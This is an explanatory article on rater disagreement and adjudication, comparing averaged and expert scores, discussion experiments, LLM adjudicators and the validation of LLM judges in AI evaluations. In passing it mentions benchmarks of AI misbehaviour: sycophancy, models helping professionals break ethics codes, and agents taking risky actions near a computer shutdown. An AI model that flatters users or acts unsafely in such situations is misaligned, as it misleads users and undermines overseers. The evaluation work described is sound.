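Sending disputed essays to a senior examiner makes little sense if a panel of ordinary raters outperforms that examiner. Researchers in Cambridge compared the two using the exam board OCR's gold tasks from 2015 to 2018, which included 10,786 scripts from 724 exam papers. They took the definitive mark, usually set by the most senior examiner, and the average mark from junior examiners, typically about 21 per paper, and checked how closely each correlated with the student's results in other exams in the same session.

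| Subjects | Definitive mark | Average of junior examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 0.788 | 0.793 |
| Modern languages | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Other subjects, including the humanities | 0.744 | 0.771 |

The average of the junior examiners' marks predicted the other results better than the definitive mark did in every group, and its advantage was largest in subjects that involve more judgment. One junior examiner's mark predicted them less well than the definitive mark, the average of two came close, and the average of three or more did better. By this measure, a senior examiner was equivalent to between two and three junior ones.

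The differences are small, and they could also arise because junior examiners give more credit for fluent writing or other signs of general ability. That would make their marks better at predicting results in other subjects without making them more accurate in this one. Still, the result supports replacing an essay's gold score with the raters' average when many raters agree on a different mark. That policy would be dangerous for an item with a hidden factual error, because the many raters who missed the error would overrule the expert who found it.

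Several raters usually cost more than one. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tried to reduce the added cost by making each reading quicker. Under the usual mark scheme for English essays, an examiner first chooses a level and then an exact mark within it. In the new "levels-only" method, the examiner stops at the level, giving 0 to 6 for content and organization and 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. Ten examiners took part, with five scoring each of 150 essays from the June 2019 exams. The researchers correlated the average scores with each student's mark for a similar essay in a different exam.

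| Method | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay | Hours per 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner, usual method | not measured | 0.63 | 149 |
| One examiner, levels only | 0.63 | 0.62 | 52 |
| Two examiners, levels only | 0.78 | 0.68 | 104 |
| Three examiners, levels only | 0.84 | 0.71 | 157 |
| Five examiners, levels only | 0.90 | 0.73 | 261 |

A single quick score predicted the other essay almost as well as a single detailed score and took about a third of the time. Three quick scores took about as long as one detailed score and predicted the other essay significantly better. The improvement is close to what independent errors would produce. If reliability rises from 0.63 to 0.84, the correlation should rise from 0.62 to about 0.72. The observed correlation was 0.71.

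Walland and Benton tried two other ways of combining several examiners' judgments. In one, examiners repeatedly chose the better of two essays. Reaching a correlation of 0.71 took ten judgments per essay, which would take 304 hours per 1,000 essays. In the other, they ranked packs of ten essays. The correlation never rose above 0.64, although the essays in that group were somewhat harder to predict by the usual method too.

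The timings come from a study without the pressure of a real exam season, while those for the usual method come from live marking. The study's timings also leave out training and monitoring. A habit that examiners share, such as favouring neat handwriting, would raise the correlation, because the examiners who marked the student's other essay probably had it too. The study does show that spending a fixed amount of time on several quick readings can beat one careful reading when the task is to judge the general quality of writing. Quick reading would be a poor way to find a specific error, such as a wrong dose. The study also didn't include adjudication, so it can't show whether three quick scores are better than two followed by a discussion of the disagreements.

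### Fairness when only some essays are read twice

Many programmes can't afford several readings of every essay. American state tests typically have a second rater score 10% to 20% of written answers, mainly to measure how well raters agree. In *The Quest for Consistency*, Palermo objects to resolving the disagreements that these checks uncover. Suppose two students, Casey and Leila, write equally good answers. Casey's is in the double-scored sample, where one rater gives it 0 and the other 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. Leila's is read once and scored 0.

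Whether an answer happens to get a second reading can have a large effect on the student's score. If an answer deserves a 1 and each rater has a 15% chance of mistakenly giving it 0, a student whose answer gets one reading has a 15% chance of losing the point. With two readings and a supervisor who is always right, the student loses the point only if both raters make the mistake, which happens about 2% of the time if their errors are independent. A second reading can also hurt a student, since the supervisor may take away a point that a lenient first rater gave by mistake.

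Palermo recommends either double-scoring and resolving every answer, or leaving the sampled disagreements unresolved and adjusting all scores statistically for differences between raters. Programmes can also use gold tasks to find inaccurate raters and then rescore the answers those raters scored. This is fairer because rescoring depends on the rater's accuracy, not on which answers were sampled. Palermo would also allow programmes to discard and rescore double-scored answers with clear signs of error, such as scores two points apart. The original objection seems to apply here too, because an answer scored by only one person has no second score to compare.

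The problem is less serious for an evaluator who wants to compare two chatbots' average scores. If the evaluator picks the answers to be scored twice at random and at the same rate for both chatbots, resolving the disagreements favours neither. Resolving them can bias the comparison if one chatbot's answers are scored twice more often, for example because raters are more likely to ask for help with them.

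## Experiments in which raters exchange reasons

Raters who discuss a disputed item usually look at it again too, so a better score afterwards doesn't prove that the discussion helped. The eye specialists and essay raters described earlier did both. A few experiments separate the two effects, mostly on tasks with known answers.

### Hearing reasons or reading again

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. Some later reconsidered their answers alone, some did so after seeing who had disagreed with them, and others discussed the disagreements in a text chat. Those who discussed became significantly more accurate. The other two groups showed no detectable improvement, but they had only 24 and 26 members,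 so a small benefit from reconsidering could have gone undetected.

Having to write down a reason may help even before anyone else reads it. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, gave a similar task to two groups. The 51 people who simply answered were right 59% of the time. The other 116 also had to justify each answer and then read an argument for the opposite one. Their first answers were right 66% of the time and their final answers 71%, so more than half of the 12-point gain came before they had read any argument about the sentence in question. Some of that early gain may come from arguments they had read about earlier sentences, or from careless people quitting when they saw how much writing the job required.

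### Written counterarguments and live discussion

Drapeau and colleagues then compared argument with voting at equal cost. They used 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard because the official rules are not obvious. For example, a president counts as having lived in the country, but working in a city doesn't count as living there. In the MicroTalk method, the first person to give an answer writes a reason for it. Anyone who later gives the opposite answer reads that reason and can switch.

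Each answer, reason or reconsideration cost 5 cents. With a budget of up to $1.20 per sentence, a majority vote was right 58% of the time, a weighted vote similar to Dawid and Skene's was right 64% of the time, and MicroTalk was right 84% of the time. Votes beyond the first three or four hardly helped, because the majority was wrong on many sentences.

The 84% depended on how participants were selected. Of the 37 people who worked under the MicroTalk method, Drapeau and colleagues kept only those whose reasons on gold tasks had scored well on a formula for complex writing, and the budget didn't include the cost of finding them. Without this filter, MicroTalk did no better than simple voting at 30 cents per sentence. In addition, the correct answer was "yes" for all 20 sentences, so anything that made people more likely to say yes would have raised accuracy, whether or not the arguments were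 good.

Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019), in *Cicero*, replaced the single written counterargument with a live chat between two people who disagreed. They tested both methods on 23 sentences, 20 of them from MicroTalk:

| | Written counterargument | Live discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 38 |
| Gain in the average person's accuracy | 6.8 points | 16.7 points |
| Time per exchange | 14 seconds | 225 seconds |
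| Pay per person per exchange | $0.05 | $0.50 |

Including the pay for first answers, live discussion cost about $0.60 per person per sentence, and the written method about $0.10. When Chen and colleagues combined everyone's answers, discussion was still 5 points more accurate than the written method with extra spending. The back-and-forth may not explain all of the gain, because people in the discussion group also wrote a reason for every answer and had slightly more exchanges per sentence. The filter for complex writing didn't improve quality in pilot tests, so Chen and colleagues trained people to recognise good arguments instead.

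The transcripts suggest the arguments themselves mattered. The researchers attributed 79% of changed answers to a persuasive argument and 18% to a better understanding of the rules. Participants also did somewhat better than others on new sentences they later answered alone (74% compared with 67%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

In a second test, 12 people solved seven word puzzles, each with about seven to ten possible answers. Discussions took about two minutes each and raised average accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. This gain matters less to an evaluator who needs one final label per item. If two thirds of people choose the right word and the rest are spread across the other options, the most common first answer is already right nearly every time.

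### Small groups compared with a large crowd

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest experiment with numerical answers. At a public event, 5,180 people working alone estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each quantity. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

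The main comparison used the 280 groups with complete data. Averaging four group answers gave an error 49% smaller than averaging all 1,400 first estimates. On questions that nobody had discussed, making a second estimate reduced the error by less than 3%.

Extra time doesn't explain the result either. For four group answers, 20 people each spend 80 seconds, including the time for their first estimates. That is enough time for 80 individual estimates. Even the average of 1,400 individual estimates was less accurate than the four group answers, because averaging can't remove an error that people share, and discussion reduced this error.

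However, a single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first estimates, and two groups' answers were no more accurate than the average of ten first estimates. Discussion reduced the typical bias but made the groups' answers differ more from one another, so the benefit appeared only after averaging several groups. When a score is an estimate, an evaluator who sends a disputed item to one panel may therefore do no better than by averaging the raters' first scores. The experiment had thousands of participants, but they discussed only four questions, and discussion might not reduce the bias on others.

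### Which disagreements discussion resolves

Besides the sentences about people and places, Schaekermann and colleagues had people judge whether product reviews were sarcastic. They analyzed 308 discussions in groups of two or three, each with one person who disagreed with the rest. Afterwards, every member privately gave a final answer, which could be "irresolvable", and chose possible causes of the disagreement from a list. The table shows how these causes related to the outcome. The last column covers only items that had a known answer and on which the group agreed.

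| Cause named by members | Reaching agreement | Agreeing on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear definition | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Contradictory evidence in the text | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Matter of taste | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Missing context | No clear effect | More likely |
| Expertise needed | No clear effect | Less likely |

The effects on agreement were large. If half the groups agree when nobody blames the definition, the fitted model predicts that about 19% of otherwise similar groups would agree when every member blames it, and about 10% when every member calls the item a matter of taste. But members named the causes after the discussion, so some may have blamed the definition because they had failed to agree.

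Disagreements caused by overlooked evidence should be the easiest to resolve, but the support for this is anecdotal. Participants described pointing out words that others had missed, yet the option for easily missed details didn't predict agreement in the model.

When the rubric is unclear, separate groups may settle on different definitions, so it is better to clarify the rule once and apply it to all affected items, including those on which raters happened to agree. When an item is truly ambiguous, the "irresolvable" option lets raters avoid a forced choice. More discussion is risky when no one in the group has the knowledge needed to answer. For example, three raters who don't know the right dose can easily agree on a wrong one, so someone should look it up.

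### How discussion can mislead

Mercier and Claidière point out in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* that averaging and voting rely on diverse, independent answers, and that discussion tends to reduce both diversity and independence. In the crowd experiment, group members' estimates moved closer together after they talked. Averaging revised estimates from people in different groups gave a 26% smaller error than averaging the same number of estimates from people who had talked to each other. Splitting a large team into separate panels and combining their results therefore makes sense.

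People may also defer to whoever sounds sure. Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory and asked how their groups had reached agreement. Participants rated sharing arguments highest, at an average of 7.7 out of 10, followed by going along with those who spoke confidently, at 6.0 to 6.9 depending on the question. Online strangers have no rank, so these experiments provide little evidence about a panel in which a junior doctor would have to contradict a senior one.

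In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and language models judge debates in which two copies of an AI model defended opposite answers to science and technology questions. Judges who were highly confident after a debate were right more often, so following confident people isn't always a mistake. But when panels of similar judges deliberated, minorities with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even when the correct minorities had been more confident. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

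The first opinion voiced can also anchor those that follow. If the first speaker says the answer about the medicine is clearly safe, the rater who had doubts about the dose may keep quiet, and the others will take the silence as agreement. The experiments above don't measure this effect, because they all collected individual answers before the discussion.

A persuasive argument can be wrong. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many people abandoned a right answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong one after reading a good one. Arguments written by the researchers changed 46% of answers, compared with 20% for arguments written by other workers, but the changes were no more likely to be corrections. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. This fits the finding that essay raters who negotiated did about as well as those whose scores were averaged.

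### Protections against group influence

Independent first ratings stop early opinions from anchoring later ones and preserve a record of the original disagreement. There is little direct evidence for them. In pilot tests by Drapeau and colleagues, showing people arguments for both sides before their first answer didn't make them more accurate. In the later experiments, showing people an opposing argument after their first answer did seem to help.

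Anonymity makes it harder to defer to rank. In the Delphi method, experts anonymously give estimates and reasons over several rounds, and a facilitator passes summaries between them. Schaekermann and colleagues used pseudonyms and text chat for similar reasons, but had no comparison group that used real names or voices.

**Private final ratings** let raters hear each other's reasons without having to agree. In Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment, raters couldn't see each other's final ratings until everyone had submitted one. Groups that began split two to one adopted the majority's rating about half the time, which the researchers take as a sign that raters weren't blindly following the majority. But the other half includes groups that never agreed. The experiment also used pseudonyms and independent first ratings, so it can't separate their effects from that of private final ratings.

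The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues offers some further support. Of the group methods tried with human judges, a weighted vote was the most accurate, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Hearing both sides also seems to matter, since individual judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one answer.

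Written reasons have the best support, from the gains in MicroTalk, and they give a later adjudicator something to check. None of these experiments directly tested hiding who gave which score from the adjudicator, but it is still a sensible precaution because it takes little effort and keeps the adjudicator from favoring a score because of who gave it. The adjudicator should still see the reasons, since a note such as "the dose is ten times too high" shows what to look up.

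### Language models as adjudicators

Adjudicators can also give a score outside the range of the raters' scores. Suppose three raters give scores of 5, 5 and 4 to the answer with the wrong dose. A vote has to choose one of these scores, and the mean has to lie between them, but an adjudicator who rereads the answer and looks up the dose can give it a 1.

Negi, Waskow and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators*, studied this difference with language models in both roles. Three models labelled the opinions in reviews of restaurants and laptops. In the simpler task, each label gave the thing discussed, the words of opinion and the sentiment. For "lobster ravioli was very salty", these are "lobster ravioli", "salty" and negative. The harder task added a category, such as food quality.

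The best of the three models then reread each text alongside all three sets of labels and wrote a final set. The researchers compared this with voting rules that either kept whole labels proposed by at least two models or took a majority vote on each part of a label. Voting on each part can combine parts from different models, but can't add a part that none of them proposed.

Adjudication clearly won on the four-part labels. The table gives results for the largest models as F1 scores, which reach 100 only if the final set contains all the human labels and no others:

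| Four-part labels | Best single model | Best voting rule | Adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 28.4 | 27.3 | 40.5 |
| Laptops | 15.8 | 12.9 | 19.0 |

On three-part labels, the largest adjudicator beat the best voting rule on two datasets and lost on the other two, with differences of at most about 2.5 points. A mid-sized adjudicator did worse than its own first labels. On one restaurant dataset, it scored 61.7, while its first labels scored 63.4 and a vote scored 66.0. Replacing it with a smaller model trained to reason step by step raised the score to 66.5, so how an adjudicator reasons can matter more than its size.

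Negi and colleagues credit the success on four-part labels to the adjudicator's ability to reread the text and supply missing parts. Their counts for the largest models support this only in part:

| Origin of the final four-part label | Adjudicator: labels (correct) | Part-by-part vote: labels (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from one model | 1,133 (451) | 1,843 (387) |
| Recombined from several | 291 (50) | 198 (7) |
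| Contains something new | 711 (84) | Impossible |
| Total | 2,135 (585) | 2,041 (394) |

The adjudicator produced 191 more correct labels than the vote. New labels account for 84 of these, and choosing and combining existing proposals better accounts for the other 107. Only 12% of the new labels were correct, compared with 40% of the copied ones, so an evaluator who uses such an adjudicator should have a person check its new labels. On the three-part task, the adjudicator copied about 96% of its labels, which helps explain why it had little advantage there.

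Some of the gain may also come from additional tuning. The researchers optimized the adjudicator's instructions on examples with human labels but did not tune the voting rules this way. On restaurant reviews, the adjudicator's F1 score for the category alone was 72, compared with 55 for the best single model, so it may just have learned how the human raters used the categories. The study also had no condition in which the best model reread the text without seeing the others' labels, so we can't tell how much those labels contributed.

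## How AI evaluations check and reconcile their human raters

Evaluations of AI systems use the same methods as exam boards and hospitals, often on only a few hundred items. The raters may be hired specialists, volunteers or the researchers themselves. Researchers often use the raters' labels to check an LLM judge, which then scores thousands of other answers. The way they settle a disagreement between raters can therefore affect many scores that no person looks at.

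### An adjudicator who overruled the majority

In *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help professionals break their own codes of ethics. They generated requests that each conflict with a clause from one of fifteen Russian codes, and paired each with a legitimate request in the same situation. An LLM judge read every answer alongside the clause and decided whether the two conflicted. To check the judge, three subject specialists rated each of 1,860 answers without seeing its verdicts, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements.

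The specialists all agreed on whether an answer broke the clause 75% of the time, so one person decided the rest. The table shows how much this mattered for the 660 answers to legitimate requests. These answers can still break a clause if the model writes something the code forbids.

| Whose verdict counts | Share of answers that break the clause | Number (of 660) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator, on every disagreement | 13.6% | 90 |
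| Majority, with the adjudicator only breaking ties | 18.9% | 125 |
| Every individual rating, unresolved | 21.3% | |
| LLM judge | 12.3% | 81 |

The adjudicator must have cleared at least 35 answers that most of the specialists had flagged. Anichkov and colleagues found no significant difference between how often the judge and the adjudicator flagged an answer. But the judge flagged 35% fewer answers than the majority of specialists did, and that gap would be significant under the same statistical test, however the two sets of flags overlapped. The finding that the judge is as strict as people therefore depends on one adjudicator's labels.

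That adjudicator may have corrected false alarms or been more lenient than the specialists. Having a second adjudicator independently judge a sample of the roughly 465 disputed answers would help show which.

The specialists also rated whether each request was plausible for the profession, and they gave the same label in 98.2% of their ratings. The two who agreed least still agreed on 94.9% of items, but their kappa was 0. Kappa is 0 whenever one rater gives every item the same label. If one rater calls every request plausible and the other calls 94.9% of them plausible, they agree on 94.9% of items, and the agreement expected by chance is also 94.9% (1 × 0.949).

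Anichkov and colleagues had expected this and chose another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, before collecting any ratings. It has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k} \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels and $\pi_k$ is the average share of ratings with label $k$. When nearly all ratings use the same label, $p_e$ is close to 0 and AC1 stays close to raw agreement. With two possible labels, the example above gives an AC1 of 0.95.

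That suits the plausibility ratings, but AC1 can overstate how well raters agree when they are looking for something rare. The two raters in the earlier safety example seldom flagged the same answer, so their kappa was only 0.16, but their AC1 would be 0.91. Anichkov and colleagues sensibly report both coefficients.

The researchers also finalized the judge's instructions before they had any human labels, so they couldn't adjust the judge to match those labels. However, the judge and the specialists both saw two notes describing how the request was designed to threaten the clause. When the researchers removed these notes from the judge's instructions, its AC1 with the adjudicated labels on the conflicting requests fell from 0.915 to 0.872, so some of the agreement may come from both having seen the notes.

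### Tied and dropped items

An adjudicated label can hide how divided the raters were. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, avoided this by storing the final label separately from the individual ones. They stopped AI agents at a risky point in a task, such as just before a computer shutdown, and had each agent write its next thought and action. Six raters first agreed on how to read the rubric. Three of them then independently labelled each sampled item on one of three questions:

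| Question | Items | All three agree | Two agree | All three differ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well did the agent recognise the risk? | 82 | 41 | 34 | 7 | 0.51 |
| What kind of action did it take? | 77 | 54 | 19 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Was the action safe? | 84 | 70 | 14 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Total | 243 | 165 | 67 | 11 | 0.74 |

Reviewers later assigned final labels to the unresolved cases but did not change the original ratings. The agreement figures therefore reflect the raters' judgments before adjudication, unlike some of the inflated figures for essays.

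The overall alpha of 0.74 still overstates agreement. Shang and colleagues note that it exceeds 0.667, a common threshold for tentative conclusions, but the average of the three separate alphas, weighted by number of items, is only 0.67. Pooling raises alpha because the disagreement expected by chance then includes mismatches that could never happen, such as one rater calling an action "safe" while another calls the same item a "refusal". The separate figures are more informative, and Shang and colleagues rest their main claims on the two questions with higher agreement.

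The raters had started with 251 items, of which eight were later excluded. Disagreement over four of them revealed that nobody could tell what the user was asking for, so Shang and colleagues removed those scenarios from the benchmark, along with others that had the same fault. The other four items had more than one defensible label. Leaving them out of the validation is reasonable, but the LLM judges will still have to choose a label for answers like these in the full benchmark.

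Five LLM judges voted on the same items, and their most common label matched the human reference on 76.5% of the 226 items where there was one. It matched on 84 of the 86 items (97.7%) where all five judges agreed, but on only about 64% of the items where they were split.

The 76.5% probably understates the panel's accuracy on the whole benchmark, because Shang and colleagues deliberately included many items that had divided the judges. If the judges were unanimous on 70% of all items, for example, the same results would imply an overall match of about 87%. But the panel matched the reference on 78.6% of items when judging whether an action was safe, while pairs of human raters agreed 88.9% of the time. That comparison should have favoured the panel, because a reference label based on three people is usually less noisy than one person's.

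### Adjudicated labels for a harmful behaviour

Sycophancy is a harmful behaviour in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Raters can't identify it from agreement alone, because the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore built an LLM judge that first checks whether the user's claim is valid and then whether the answer should have challenged it.

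The researchers checked the judge in two ways. First, three of them labelled 299 answers separately, discussed their disagreements, and then finalised their own labels without having to agree. The judge matched the majority on 275 answers (92.0%). Second, five experts produced adjudicated labels for 99 difficult examples, and the judge matched 92.9% of them (95% interval 86% to 97%). The judge had not seen those 99 examples, although its instructions contained 27 others from the same collection.

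The similar results are reassuring, because the two sets of labels came from different people and procedures. But the first set came from researchers who had worked on the definition of sycophancy, so it provides little evidence of whether outsiders would apply the definition the same way.

The judge's 7% error rate matters because it is about as large as the main effect. Placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. If the judge is wrong on 7% of both sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, with or without a profile, its errors multiply the true difference by 0.93 + 0.93 − 1 = 0.86, so the true increase would be about 8 points. But if the judge is more likely to wrongly label answers sycophantic when a profile is present, its errors could create part of the difference. An evaluator could test this by adjudicating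 separate samples with and without profiles.

### Items of known quality

Some evaluations include items of known quality, though often to check the raters as a group instead of screening them individually. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, collected 153,578 ratings of how well models continue a conversation, with five raters for each continuation. They also included two kinds of continuation whose quality they knew, which were rephrased versions of what the human writer had written and random text. The raters scored the rephrased versions highest and the random text lowest.

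This shows that the raters were reading and knew which end of the scale was which, but not whether they could tell a good answer from a slightly worse one, because almost anyone can recognise random text. The rephrased version was easy too, since the raters were comparing each continuation with the human original.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed changes to code). The patches in the main analysis had already passed an automated test. Each patch had only one reviewer, who either accepted it or requested changes, so there were no disagreements to resolve. METR paid the maintainers a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

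The maintainers reviewed the AI patches mixed with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They weren't told who had written each patch, and they accepted only about 68% of the human-written ones.

METR didn't dismiss anyone over this result, and doing so would have been a mistake, because an earlier acceptance is another reviewer's opinion, possibly from a time when the project had different standards. The maintainers also rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that many rejections were over details.

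METR instead divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. On average, the automated test's scores were 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it. Reporting only the AI patches' acceptance rate would have counted some of the maintainers' strictness against the models.

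The acceptance rate used for the adjustment is imprecise because it is based on only 47 patches. Its 95% interval is 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score in the example could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR acknowledges that its error margins do not include this uncertainty.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad ones, the share of good patches would be (34 − 10) / (68 − 10), or 41%, instead of 50%. Measuring how often they accept bad patches requires patches known to be bad. METR had 31 similar patches, which covered 27 problems and had failed the automated test. The maintainers reviewed these too, and approved a failing patch for only one of the problems. That suggests they seldom accept bad patches, at least when a test can detect the fault.

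Evaluators can also test an LLM judge on items written to have a known correct label. Before using their judge, Anichkov and colleagues tested it in 110 runs on eleven answers they had written to break a clause, and it never judged any of them compliant. But a judge that flagged everything would also have passed this test, and with only eleven answers, the result is consistent with a judge that misses up to about a quarter of such cases.

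A later test checked for the opposite error. The researchers took 300 answers that the judge had flagged and replaced the clause with one from a different profession's code. Since the new clause had nothing to do with the situation, the judge should have cleared the answer, and it did 91.3% of the time. To check that the clauses were irrelevant, someone read 30 of the pairs without knowing the judge's verdicts and found that none of the new clauses applied. This method produces hundreds of gold tasks with little work, and it doesn't require anyone to be better than the judge at spotting violations.

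### Comparing a judge with one rater or with several

Researchers often justify an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The measured agreement depends on whether they compare the judge with individual raters or with a label that combines the raters' answers.

Suppose three raters and a judge are each right on 85% of yes-or-no items, with independent errors. Any two of them agree 74.5% of the time. The majority of the three raters is right on 93.9% of items, so the judge agrees with the majority 80.7% of the time. The judge therefore seems to agree with the raters more than they agree with each other, even though it is no more accurate than any of them.

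In TenetBench, pairs of specialists had an AC1 of 0.73 to 0.84 on whether an answer broke the clause. The judge's AC1 with the adjudicated label was 0.915 on the conflicting requests. The judge's figure is higher partly because the adjudicated label is less noisy than a single specialist's label.

Four other evaluations compare a judge with individual raters:

- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI, had six people label 30 responses each, with two people for every response.
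- *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used five experts and judges for three different questions.
- Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had people and six LLM judges choose the better of two answers, with ties allowed, for 120 pairs.
- *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when a user disagrees with them. The table gives its hardest question, what became of the model's original claim.

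| Evaluation | Kappa between judge and individual raters | Kappa between raters |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | 0.66 to 0.88 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| Casu and colleagues | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.30 to 0.41 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The best judges come close to an ordinary rater on this measure, unlike the weaker ones in the third row. Small samples limit these comparisons. The figure for raters in the first row comes from 90 pairs of labels, too few to rule out the possibility that a judge is several points worse than a person.

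The third row also depends on dropping a rater. Casu and colleagues started with six and excluded one who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 compared with 0.56). Without gold tasks, they couldn't tell whether this rater was careless or had noticed things the others missed. On pairs where both the judge and the human chose a winner, the same judge came first with five raters, with all six and with the majority label, but the order in the middle changed.

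A judge can have a similar kappa to people and still make different mistakes. In the last row, the judge matched the human raters on only 44.9% of the responses that both had labelled the same way. It should have done well on these if, as the researchers concluded, the difficulty lay largely in the fine distinctions between the four labels. (A kappa of 0.52 normally requires agreement on well over half of the items, so it and the 44.9% probably come from different samples.) When the researchers merged the four labels into two, for whether the model kept or dropped its claim, the match rose to 85.2%, so an evaluator could trust this judge with that simpler question but not with the choice among four labels.

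Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that models and people can still find the same texts difficult. They and 13 language models separately labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written rules and no discussion. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The models disagreed with each other mostly on the texts that also divided people. The researchers suggest having people review the texts on which several models disagree, then using what the reviewers learn to clarify the rules. This finds unclear rules and borderline texts with little human effort, though some of those texts may have no single correct label. It can't find mistakes on which all the models agree, just as comparing human raters can't find mistakes they all make.

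### High agreement with few errors found

A judge can agree with people almost all the time and still be of little use for finding mistakes. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is labeled as the better English. Native speakers don't support the label in 5.5% of pairs. Benchmark builders would like language models to find these pairs so that they don't have to pay people to check the whole benchmark.

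The models that simply chose the better sentence agreed with the majority of a separate group of native speakers on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs. A panel of five people agreed with that majority on 93.4%. A program that always endorsed the benchmark's choice, without reading either sentence, would also score higher than the panel, at about 94.5%.

A panel of models flagged only 1.7% of pairs, so it missed at least two thirds of the bad ones. Six of the seven methods tested were worse at finding bad pairs than a single native speaker. Accepting the models' judgments would leave most of the bad pairs in the benchmark. Because the models already agree with the benchmark on those pairs, they would score higher on the supposedly cleaned version than they should.

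The opposite claim, that a judge's mistakes hardly matter, can be equally misleading. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) had one person relabel 521 fields from AI-written references, such as the DOI, and the person disagreed with the LLM judge on 102 of them. Replacing the judge's labels with the human ones changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. But an exact-match program had settled 94.1% of all fields without the judge, and the 521 were a 15% sample of the rest, or about 0.9% of the total, so changing 102 labels could hardly have moved overall accuracy by more. If the judge and the person disagreed equally often on all the fields the judge had labelled, the change could be as large as 1.2 points. The paper's other test is more convincing, because the ranking of the models stayed the same when every field the judge had labelled was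 left out.

Evaluators also need to check the label that enters the final result. Many judging systems combine several decisions, and if five decisions are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be right only 77% of the time. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) therefore validates the final labels instead of each step. Its six raters were the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two advanced language models. The researchers report the judge's agreement with each group separately. This matters because the two models may make the same mistakes as the judge.

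### When the gold answer is wrong

A faulty gold answer can survive several rounds of human checking. SWE-bench Verified, the source of the tasks in METR's study, contains 500 programming problems that people had screened for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem separately. If any of them reported a fault, another team checked it.

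The second check is essential with six reviewers because their false alarms add up, as they do when evaluators keep the most severe score. The second team can remove these false alarms, and having six reviews makes it less likely that a real fault goes unnoticed.

The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. If none of those 82 could be solved fairly, a perfect model would score about 84%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests checked for details of the solution that the problem didn't require, so they could reject working code. The audit can't give the total number of faults because OpenAI selected problems that a model had failed, and tests that are too easy to pass would mostly be among the problems it had solved.

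These faults also affect the METR study, which counted every patch that failed the automated test as one the maintainers would reject. The maintainers' reviews of failing patches supported that assumption, but those reviews covered only 27 problems.

Like SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro has flawed tasks, which OpenAI describes in *Separating signal from noise*. The company traces many of the flaws to the tasks' origin in real software projects. People wrote the tests to check one particular change after long discussions, so the tests can be too strict for a model that sees only a short description of the problem.

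Physicists have found similar faults in physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), a team of physicists re-examined cases and matched each problem to someone who knew the subfield. The auditor first checked the question and the reference answer, and only then looked at whether the model was right. Each case received one of three labels:

- **Benchmark error**, if the question was unclear or the reference answer was wrong.
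- **Grader error**, if the model was right but the grading had failed to recognise it, for example because the model wrote the same formula in another form.
- **Model error**, if the model was wrong.

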